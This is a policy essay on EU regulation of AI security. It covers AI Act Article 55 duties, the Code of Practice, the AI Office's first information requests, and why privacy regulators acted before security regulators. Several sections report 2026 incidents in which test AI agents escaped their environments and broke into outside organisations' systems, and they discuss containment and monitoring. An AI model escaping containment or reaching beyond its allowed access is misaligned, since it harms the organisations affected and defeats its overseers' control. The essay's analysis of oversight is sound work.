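| Action | Who is responsible | Date |
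|---|---|---|
| Set up an EU capacity to evaluate AI models, including for cybersecurity | Commission | 2027 |
| Write a blueprint for access to models with advanced cyber capabilities | Commission and ENISA | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Build a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity work | ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Issue guidance on AI-powered threats and on using AI in security work | ENISA | From the third quarter of 2026 |
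| Update the way organisations handle software vulnerabilities | Commission, member states, ENISA and industry | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| Start a pilot campaign to secure critical open-source software | ENISA | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Launch a competition for AI-powered cybersecurity tools | Commission | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Offer public computing power for models used in cyber defence | Commission and member states | No date |
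| Develop training for security professionals | Commission, member states and industry | Last quarter of 2026 |

These measures could help a hospital or electricity company defend itself, but they put little pressure on providers. The Commission says the access blueprint will not create new obligations for them. The new evaluation capacity will support compliance with the AI Act but will not certify it. The testing platform is for trying out AI in security work, not for checking whether a model complies with the Act.

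In parts of the plan, the Commission sounds more like a worried customer than a regulator. It complains that providers, mostly outside Europe, decide who may use their most capable models and do not explain their criteria. It wants the blueprint to include contingency measures in case a company or a foreign government withdraws access. It also notes that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. A regulator that depends on a company for important defensive tools may find it harder to be strict with that company, although nothing in the plan suggests that this has happened.

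The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the EU's legal framework as fit to deal with cybersecurity in the age of AI. That was generous in July 2026, because the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the main duties in the Cyber Resilience Act would not apply for another seventeen months, and the plan itself urged member states to put NIS2 into national law "as a matter of urgency". The framework may well be adequate once all of it applies.

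### Security fines in other industries and leaks at AI companies

Data protection authorities have punished weak security at many other companies. The Irish DPC fined Meta €17 million in March 2022 after twelve data breaches. It found that Meta could not readily show what it had done to protect users' data. In September 2024 the DPC fined Meta another €91 million for storing some users' passwords in readable form.

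In 2020 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office fined British Airways £20 million over an attack that exposed the details of more than 400,000 customers. In June 2025 Germany's federal data protection authority fined Vodafone €45 million, including €30 million for weak identity checks on its customer portal and telephone hotline. These are only two large cases, but they show that privacy authorities can investigate technical security failures and will fine companies for them.

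Language model providers have had similar failures. Within days of DeepSeek releasing its R1 model, security researchers found that the company had left a database open to the internet. According to NÚKIB, the database contained more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories and secret keys, and outsiders could take full control of it. If any of the chats came from people in Europe, there was a strong case for an inquiry under Articles 32 to 34 of the GDPR.

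European privacy authorities mostly pursued matters other than security. Christakis and Raj identify five recurring concerns in the authorities' DeepSeek cases: transparency, data flows to China, the use of personal data for training, children, and the lack of an EU representative. The open database is not among them. The Garante cited Article 32, but in relation to storing data in China.

South Korea's privacy regulator looked more closely at the technology. Christakis and Raj report that it found security vulnerabilities at DeepSeek, including problems with access to the company's development systems, and that DeepSeek fixed them during the inspection. The regulator also told DeepSeek to strengthen its security and planned follow-up inspections at least twice a year. A privacy authority can therefore get a language model provider to repair technical weaknesses, if the authority has the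 expertise and the provider wants to stay in the market.

OpenAI had a smaller incident in November 2025, when an intruder copied data from Mixpanel, a company OpenAI used to analyse traffic on the website for its API customers. The data included some customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations, but not their conversations, passwords or payment details. OpenAI told the people affected and stopped using Mixpanel.

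Under the GDPR, a company that handles data on another's behalf must tell its client about a breach without undue delay. The client must then decide whether the breach poses enough risk to report to the authority. OpenAI also had to choose suppliers that offered sufficient guarantees of security. The DPC, by then OpenAI's lead authority, seems not to have announced an inquiry or a fine over the incident, though it may have asked OpenAI about it privately.

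## The AI Office's first security inquiries

National cybersecurity agencies could warn people about a language model, but they could not make its developer protect it better. The AI Act gives the AI Office such a power over companies with the most capable models. Those companies have had security duties since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. By then, two of the companies had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

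### Four duties for the most capable models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a hundred times the Commission's threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate models below the 10²⁵ threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets that threshold or will meet it, which can be long before anyone outside the company uses the model.

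Providers of these models must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

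The cybersecurity duty covers physical infrastructure because a thief could take a model's weights from a server room as well as over a network. The Act does not define the "adequate" protection it requires. Its preamble suggests securing the weights, algorithms, servers and datasets, and controlling who can access them, in proportion to the risk. Providers could comply in very different ways, and the AI Office would have to show why a particular provider's arrangements fell short.

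Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This grace period is unlikely to matter for the incidents of summer 2026, which seem to have involved newer models.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other providers have to show this another way. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers are signatories.

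The safety and security chapter turns the four duties into ten commitments. A signatory writes a framework that explains how it identifies risks and how much risk it will accept. It then gives the AI Office a report on each model, explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; cyber offence; and loss of control, which means that people can no longer direct or stop a model. An agent that leaves a test and breaks into another company's systems involves both cyber offence and loss of control.

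The Code's cybersecurity provisions require a signatory to state which attackers it intends to withstand, including outside criminals and its own staff, and to protect weights it has not yet released. Under the Code, providers should also treat the model itself as a possible insider threat and run it in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. These provisions about the model are much closer to what went wrong in 2026 than anything in Article 55.

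Signatories must also have independent evaluators test a model before release, unless it is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They must monitor the model's behavior after release. The Code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines for a first incident report, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

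The Code has two weaknesses as a basis for enforcement. It cannot extend the law, so the Commission would have to prove a breach of the Act, not just of the Code. Much also depends on providers' judgement and their own accounts of what they did. An open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, asks the EU to build the capacity to check those accounts. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories want the EU to check, for example, how much computing power providers used and how their models performed in evaluations.

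### From a request for information to a fine

The Commission's formal powers, which it treats as a fallback if informal dialogue fails, are in four articles of the Act.

| Step | Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 91 | Demand documents and answers | It needs them to assess compliance |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
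| Measures | 93 | Request changes, or ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine | 101 | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

The €15 million figure matters only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring a measure during an inquiry, even if the provider's security was good.

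The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure when evaluating it. The Commission can have at least as much access as the provider's own employees. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, a sensible precaution because a company that could watch the tests might learn how to pass them. Outside experts must be independent of the provider, and the Commission looks at their contracts over at least the previous twelve months.

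Article 93 lets the Commission ask providers to take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and EU representatives, but this provision does not mention Article 55, which covers security. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If it suspects poor security, it may therefore have to test the model before it can ask for a specific fix. A provider can shorten the process by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

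In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission needs only a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. This power is closer to the Garante's urgent order against ChatGPT than the mildly worded requests in Article 93 are.

A provider would have a good argument against such an order, though. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures, and the Commission adopted the regulation under procedural provisions. A court might find that procedural rules cannot create a power to block a product. The Commission does not seem to have used the power so far.

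To fine a provider, the Commission opens proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The company can see the documents behind the findings. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from its end, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

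The Commission does not have to take these steps in order, and it can use its investigative powers before opening proceedings. In its first case, it has strong reason to start by questioning the provider, because a court will expect evidence and the provider holds nearly all of it.

### The two incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the agent that broke into Hugging Face had left the environment in which the company was testing its cyber abilities. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also mentions a hacking incident involving a Meta model.

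OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission before they told the public. An official quoted by Euronext said the companies would provide more information and that the Commission might follow up "more formally". On 31 July, two days before the Commission gained its powers, senior officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

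It is less clear whether the law required the companies to report. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a software company might cause none of these, though it might count as a breach of fundamental rights duties if the intruder reached personal data.

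Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The definition supports their worry because it focuses on the harm that resulted. A provider might not have to report an escape that showed a serious loss of control but did little damage. The Code is better because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately, but only signatories have agreed to it.

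In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on an incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, though the article's headline suggests that OpenAI broke the rules.

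### The requests of August and October

The AI Office's first formal requests, dated 24 August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that it now expects providers to have their documents ready.

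Two days later Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of questions. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said these included developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The security questions went only to some developers of the most advanced models, so the figure of more than 30 refers to the copyright inquiries.

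The security questions covered three subjects:

- **Security.** The Commission asked how providers protect their models and the physical infrastructure, and how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model.
- **External evaluation.** It wanted to know how much access outside evaluators get and what companies do with safety recommendations from outside.
- **Monitoring of use.** It asked how companies watch what happens with a model after release.

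In October Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the Commission, that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (quoted in Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The AI Office therefore treats containment as part of security, although Article 55's cybersecurity duty seems aimed mainly at theft and tampering.

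"Simple" is probably a legal term here. In EU competition law, a company cannot be fined for declining to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. The Commission can then repeat its questions in a binding decision. Euractiv describes a similar process under the AI Act, in which a company that does not answer receives a second request and then risks a fine. Article 101 does not require that second request, so the Commission seems to have chosen the gentler procedure.

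Reports from the autumn appear to contradict the August date. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. The discrepancy arises partly because the two names only became public that month. News broke on 9 October that Virkkunen had named both companies in an interview (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). She also said that several Chinese companies had received binding requests. Until then the Commission had confirmed the requests without naming any recipients, as Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) points out.

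The Commission seems to have made a second round of inquiries. By 24 November, according to Uuk's summary of a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

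The AI Office probably sent general security questions from 24 August and more specific questions about the incidents later in the autumn. Stanciuc describes the October requests as seeking details of the breaches and of any victims in the EU, which fits the second round much better than the first. But OpenAI or Anthropic may not have received the August questions. Virkkunen said at the time that some providers had not received a request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months.

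The later questions suggest that voluntary cooperation was no longer enough. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The Scientific Panel had also warned Virkkunen that many incidents might be going unreported. That would explain why the Commission asked the companies how many incidents had occurred rather than relying on the cases they had chosen to publish.

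### Whether the Act covers testing

Both incidents happened during tests, and Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service. If this exemption applies, the Commission may have no infringement to punish, however bad the companies' precautions were.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought its drafters had not foreseen agents that escape from a test, and that it would be a stretch to say a company had put an agent into service just because the agent escaped.

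The Act's definitions support him. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time as part of a business. Putting a system into service means supplying it for its first use, or starting to use it oneself, for its intended purpose. An agent that breaks into another company has not been supplied to anyone, and OpenAI did not intend it to enter Hugging Face. The definition of a general-purpose model also supports him, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release.

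But Scannell's argument only works for models that were not yet on the market. Euronews reported that both incidents involved such models. However, accounts of the Anthropic case differ on whether it involved one recent model or several, and the exemption would not cover later tests of a model that customers could already use. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat everything a provider develops from the same large training run as one model, so a new version of a product already on sale might not count as a new model. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission could use them to narrow the exemption.

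An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different answer, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase but could enforce it if a model escaped and affected the EU market, "as was the case for Hugging Face". The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why someone should be responsible, but it does not solve the legal problem. The exemption ends when a company releases a model, and Article 2(8) does not mention effects on the market. The definition of systemic risk does mention them, but it covers which dangers providers have to consider, not when their duties begin.

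The Commission might find more support in the last sentence of Article 2(8), which excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, since an agent inside Hugging Face's systems was operating in the real world. But the Act defines this kind of testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data on whether it meets the rules. That definition fits a planned trial, such as testing a recruitment tool with real applicants, better than an accident.

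The official's argument also depends on facts that the Commission may not have for both companies. Euronews reported that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU. Nobody seems to have publicly established a similar link for the three organisations in the Anthropic case, and the Commission was still asking where the incidents had affected the EU.

People familiar with the matter described to Bloomberg a third argument, that even if research itself is exempt, the incidents could show that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. Article 55 gives this argument a firm starting point, because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from "the development" of a model as well as from its release and use. The preamble refers to appropriate measures along the model's entire lifecycle. Providers also have to notify the Commission of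 some models before release, so the Act clearly applies to some of what happens before then.

The companies could reply that "development" refers to choices that cause problems after release, such as training on dangerous material. The word would then still have a purpose, and the exemption for testing would keep its full meaning. They could add that a general duty should not override a specific exemption. This is a serious argument, but it would have a strange result. A provider would have to consider whether its released model could hack other companies, but would have no duty under the Act to prevent the same model from doing so a week before release.

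Of the two arguments for applying the Act, the one about risk assessment is stronger because it relies on the wording of Article 55. It would be stronger still if the company later released the model in the EU, because the exemption would no longer apply and the company would have to show that it had assessed the model's risks and dealt with them. The Commission could then ask what the company learned from the incident and whether it changed anything before release, without having to prove that the test itself broke the law.

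The dispute matters less for the requests for information. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in the EU that fall under Article 55, so the Commission can ask about their security and risk assessment whether or not the exemption applies. The exemption is decisive only if the Commission wants to fine them for what happened during the tests.

### The position in December 2026

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Its sources said the proceedings could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc, who relays the report, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. The two accounts are compatible, since officials can prepare a case before anyone has decided to open it. By 6 December the Commission had neither announced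 proceedings nor publicly found that either company had broken the Act.

Opening proceedings would not establish an infringement either. The Commission would still need to send preliminary findings, hear the companies and adopt a decision, and it could close the case without a fine. The open letter to EU leaders urges the Commission to be ready to take every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

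Timing would also complicate a fine. Article 55's duties had applied to the companies since August 2025, but the article on fines did not apply until 2 August 2026, after both incidents had become public. EU law generally forbids penalties that did not exist when the conduct took place, and both companies would surely raise this in court. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the same weaknesses in testing or risk assessment continued after 2 August. The companies' answers to its questions about what they have changed since the incidents could provide that evidence.

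## Why privacy regulators came first

If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, it will do so more than three and a half years after Italy's Garante ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data. That gap has at least six plausible explanations, and several could be true at once.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Timing: privacy law was already in force | Other regulators act soon after they gain powers |
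| Readiness: every member state had a staffed privacy authority | Any authority with enough skilled staff acts early, including security agencies |
| Complaints: individuals and campaign groups could ask for a privacy case | Most orders and fines begin with a complaint |
| Competence: member states control much of security, and ENISA cannot fine | Security agencies advise, warn and set rules for their own governments |
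| Visible harms: the early problems looked like privacy problems | Security failures go to security authorities once they become public |
| Political reluctance: governments did not want to burden the AI industry | Regulators close to politics hold back even when they have powers |

Nearly all of these explanations predict an active privacy regulator and a quiet security regulator in 2023, so cases where their predictions differ are more useful for choosing between them.

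### Security failures that became privacy cases

The ChatGPT leak of March 2023 was a highly visible security failure, but Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, took the lead rather than a cybersecurity agency. The visibility of the harm therefore does not explain which authority acted. The leak prompted the Garante to open a case when it did. The case examined legal grounds, privacy notices and age checks, a scope largely determined by the GDPR.

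DeepSeek allows a closer comparison because privacy and security authorities examined the same product within six months of each other. The Czech agency NÚKIB had more detailed technical findings than Italy's Garante, but it could only tell Czech organisations how to treat the product, whereas the Garante imposed a ban. They acted differently because they had different legal powers over the company, which fits the explanations based on timing and competence much better than the one based on visible harms.

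The national security agencies lacked a law that clearly let them give orders to a foreign model developer. The fact that security is largely a national matter can't be the decisive reason they acted later, because national authorities enforce the GDPR too, and Christoph thinks that dividing that work among 27 countries has slowed it down.

NIS2 probably covers companies that sell access to their models through an API, yet no cybersecurity authority seems to have used it against a language model provider before August 2026. Late national laws explain part of this, and doubt over whether a model service counts as cloud computing probably explains the rest. An authority with a new law and unclear jurisdiction over a company has easier targets, such as hospitals and power stations. Privacy regulators faced much less doubt about whether the GDPR applied.

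### Twenty-two days in August 2026

The AI Office provides the best comparison of a regulator before and after it gained the power to compel answers. For a year it had staff, and the companies it supervised had security duties. By the end of July 2026 there had also been two well-publicised break-ins it could ask about. But it could not compel anyone to answer until 2 August, and Mätzler dates its first formal requests to 24 August.

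In May, Christoph had said the office might send routine requests soon after gaining its powers, or might wait for something to go wrong. Things went wrong first, which gave the office a special reason to hurry and made it a little harder to tell which approach it was taking. But no security incident had prompted its copyright questions, so the office was evidently working through its new duties as well as reacting to the news.

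However, a request for information is an easy first step. The Commission was also quick to open proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, but it took another two years to impose a €120 million fine, the first under that law (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The speed of the August requests is good evidence that missing powers explain the earlier silence, but it is weak evidence about whether the AI Office will impose sanctions.

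### Staff and budgets

The AI Office did not exist when the Garante issued its order against ChatGPT. The Commission established it almost ten months later, on 24 January 2024 (OECD, *EU AI Office*, 2026). In *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that by December 2024 the office had around 85 staff, of whom only about 30 worked specifically on the AI Act. He wanted more than 200.

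| Body | Staff | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Irish DPC | 251 in December 2024, 295 at the end of 2025 | All data protection work |
| AI Office | About 85 in December 2024, more than 140 in 2026 | The whole office |
| AI Office, safety unit | 36 to just over 40 in 2026 | Advanced models and systemic risk |
| ENISA | 83 posts in 2025 and in 2026 | Permanent and temporary posts, without contract staff |

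The lower figure for the safety unit comes from The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Virkkunen gave the higher one in an answer to a parliamentary question, which Pisonero Hernández reported. Christoph cites a recommendation by the policy organisation Pour Demain that the Commission have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That would be about four times the size of the present safety unit, although some of the office's other staff probably supervise these models too. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources were not growing in line with its tasks.

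Despite its larger staff, the DPC may have had no more people working on language models than the AI Office did. Its employees deal with every kind of personal data, from hospital records to location tracking, and generative AI accounts for only about a fifth of their contact with companies.

Budgets are harder to compare. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the office's funding at €46.5 million, using a figure from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. ENISA's listed budget falls from €51.2 million in 2025 to €27.2 million in 2026, mostly because its *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2026 financial year* (2026) enters no amount for outside funding of particular projects. The EU's own contribution rose slightly, to €26.5 million. Of the 2026 total, €16 million goes to staff and €5.6 million to core operations, a small sum for an agency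 that advises 27 countries on cybersecurity.

The think tank interface concluded that ENISA's tasks did not match its resources, and that one remedy would be to narrow those tasks considerably. The European Commission has since proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act, which sets the agency's mandate. Its *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) accompanied the proposal in January.

Still, a larger ENISA could not have fined OpenAI either. Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI were established technical agencies long before ChatGPT appeared, and they produced only advice on language models. The privacy authorities all had staff and the same powers, but only the Italian and Irish ones obtained much. Readiness helps explain how the Garante could act within ten days of the leak, but not why other well-staffed bodies in both fields did so little.

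### Complaints

If complaints from individuals and campaign groups were the main reason for the imbalance, the strongest privacy measures should have started with them.

In the Italian ChatGPT case, the Garante acted on its own initiative. Complaints that people and organisations filed elsewhere about ChatGPT and DeepSeek have not led to a published decision, which is not unusual under the GDPR. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) reports Noyb's calculation that only 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities end in a fine.

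Complaints therefore explain why so many files exist, and perhaps why authorities could not ignore the subject, but very little about which regulators acted first.

Mätzler reports that the AI Office has since launched its own complaint tool, along with a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. The whistleblower tool may be the most useful for security. A person can notice that a chatbot has invented a criminal record for them, but usually only an employee would know that a provider had protected its model weights poorly.

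### The United Kingdom

Britain separates technical expertise from enforcement more sharply than the EU does. The government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. It is not a regulator and depends on companies to give it access. The Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, can issue binding orders and fines.

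Transformer reports that the institute began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's funding, and escaped much of the usual civil service bureaucracy. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, compared this approach to a start-up within government. At least two people left the AI Office to work at the institute in 2025.

This institute has the money and expertise to be among the most active enforcers in Europe, but it has enforced nothing because no law allows it to. In October 2023, the privacy regulator sent a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap, the company behind Snapchat, over My AI, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. The regulator provisionally concluded that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks, particularly for children. Snap redid its assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty. Snap rented its model, so it was not a language model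 provider in the narrow sense, but the outcome resembles several of the Irish cases.

The comparison with Britain is strong evidence that readiness alone is not a sufficient explanation. It is weaker evidence about timing, because both systems started with the same privacy law.

A company may also be more willing to show an unreleased model to testers who have no power to fine the company. The Next Web reports that the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The companies may have feared enforcement, but they may also have worried about secrecy or preferred testers they already knew.

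### Political pressure

Political reluctance is the hardest explanation to test, because a regulator that holds back for political reasons will rarely admit it. It can't directly explain why the Commission didn't act in 2023, when it had no AI Act powers. But politics may have shaped the Act's timetable. Lawmakers chose to leave a year between the duties on general-purpose models and the power to enforce them, and they later postponed the high-risk rules partly because of the cost to companies.

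They kept the original start date for the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, even though the companies most affected were mostly American and among the richest in the industry. If they had wanted to spare AI companies in general, they would have postponed those powers too.

American pressure grew after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The Centre for Future Generations cites Vice President JD Vance's attacks on the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, and a White House memo that proposed tariffs against countries that heavily fine American technology firms. It suspects that the pressure delayed the Commission's case against X. A Commission official told the Centre that the pace was also slow because mistakes could lead to long and expensive appeals, which is plausible given what happened to the Italian fine.

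The Commission fined X in December 2025. Cook and Chan report that in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's attempt to have the EU's General Court annul the fine, and that a Commission spokesperson said it would defend the decision. Fines under the Digital Services Act totalled about €870 million by the end of August 2026, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). AliExpress and Temu, which both have Chinese parent companies, accounted for €750 million of that. Three fines are too few to establish a pattern of gentler treatment for American companies, and the cases against the two shopping sites concerned different failures.

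Privacy authorities should be less exposed to this pressure, because they are independent of their governments and do not negotiate trade agreements. But enforcement can be slow even without a political cause. The independent Irish DPC has spent more than two years on Google's PaLM 2 model without announcing a decision.

### What existing regulators do with new technology

An older regulator often reaches a new technology first. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog explained how the US Federal Trade Commission became the country's main privacy regulator. It had no general privacy statute, so it relied largely on a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices that was decades older than the internet. It settled most of its cases, and lawyers studied the settlements almost as if they were court judgments.

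The GDPR played a similar role in Europe. It was broad and already in force, and authorities often preferred reaching an agreement to issuing a ruling. But the American settlements were public, so other companies could work out what the regulator expected. Companies can seldom do this with the DPC's dealings, which are mostly confidential.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies value their autonomy and tend to avoid tasks far from their central mission. On this view, agencies are more selective about taking on new work than Solove and Hartzog's account might suggest. Wilson's argument fits the Garante rather well. Faced with a leak, it turned to the matters it dealt with every day and hardly addressed the quality of OpenAI's security. Wilson was writing about American agencies long before language models, so his argument can only suggest the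 Garante's motive.

### How well each explanation fits

Timing is the explanation with the strongest support, if it means that a law was in force and clearly covered the provider. It fits the ChatGPT leak, DeepSeek, the British institute and the AI Office's quick start, and NIS2 shows why clear coverage matters. Legal authority is a large part of the same explanation. ENISA and the British institute had relevant expertise but no power to give a company orders.

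Readiness is a moderately strong explanation. It mattered most in 2023, when the AI Office did not exist, and it may matter again if a unit of about 40 people has to prove a complicated case against OpenAI. The evidence that complaints and visible harms caused the imbalance is weak, though harms clearly influenced when authorities acted and what they asked. Political reluctance may explain slow or mild enforcement since 2025, but there is little evidence that it caused the original imbalance.

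None of the six explains why Italy was the one to act. About thirty national authorities had the same powers in March 2023, and only one used them to stop ChatGPT. Without the Garante, the record of binding action against language model products before the summer of 2024 would be close to empty. The law allowed privacy regulators to act first, but they did so this quickly only because one authority was unusually willing.

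### Whether activity amounts to dominance

Even if all this is true, "dominated" may be too strong a word. Privacy authorities opened many cases and wrote a great deal of guidance, but few of their sanctions have lasted. The EDPB's annual report for 2025 describes a year spent on legal certainty, simpler compliance and cooperation between regulators. National authorities imposed €1.15 billion in fines that year, according to MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025*. Less than half a percent of that total came from the only fine known to concern a language model product, Italy's €5 million fine on Luka, the maker of Replika.

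The objection is right about sanctions. With the ChatGPT fine annulled, the privacy authorities' lead rests on the Italian ban on DeepSeek and the Luka fine, whose fate is unclear. Still, security regulators had sanctioned no provider by August 2026. The lead is much larger by the other two measures, formal actions and changes to products. Nobody has identified a European security regulator that, before August 2026, obtained changes from a language model provider comparable to those OpenAI, Meta and X conceded to privacy authorities.

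### Content rules as a third strand

Another objection is that enforcement was more active under the Digital Services Act than in either privacy or security. By early 2025 the Centre for Future Generations had counted 86 enforcement actions under it against the largest platforms and search engines, compared with 20 under the GDPR, the AI Act and the EU's digital competition law combined. The count includes requests for information, and it seems to include only a small selection of GDPR cases, because national authorities issue far more decisions than that. Most of the 86 actions also had nothing to do with language models. Still, privacy regulators did not dominate European technology enforcement as a whole.

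For language models, the main case is Grok. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation also covers whether X should have sent the Commission a separate risk assessment before introducing them. The Irish DPC's inquiry followed in February, so content regulators moved before privacy regulators here.

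Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual risk assessment reports. None of them assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle writes that people used Grok to generate at least 23,000 such images. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X had no right to leave it out. Her argument is convincing for the version built into the platform, where users could post a request and get the altered picture in public, but it would be harder to apply to a separate Grok app.

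By early December the Commission had not announced an outcome. That week a new ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect under the AI Act. Vergnolle wonders whether the EU needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the existing one. The two rules differ in scope, though, since the ban covers tools that have no connection to a large platform.

The Digital Services Act now also covers ChatGPT, which the Commission designated a Very Large Online Search Engine at the end of August 2026. The category is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159 million for ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI must assess and reduce risks to matters such as children's safety, mental health, elections and public security, undergo independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover,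 double the AI Act's 3%.

Hajdari gives the end of November as the deadline for these duties, but the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives January 2027. The Commission's date must be right, because the law allows four months from the notification. So the strictest content rules did not bind ChatGPT before August 2026 or in the four months after it.

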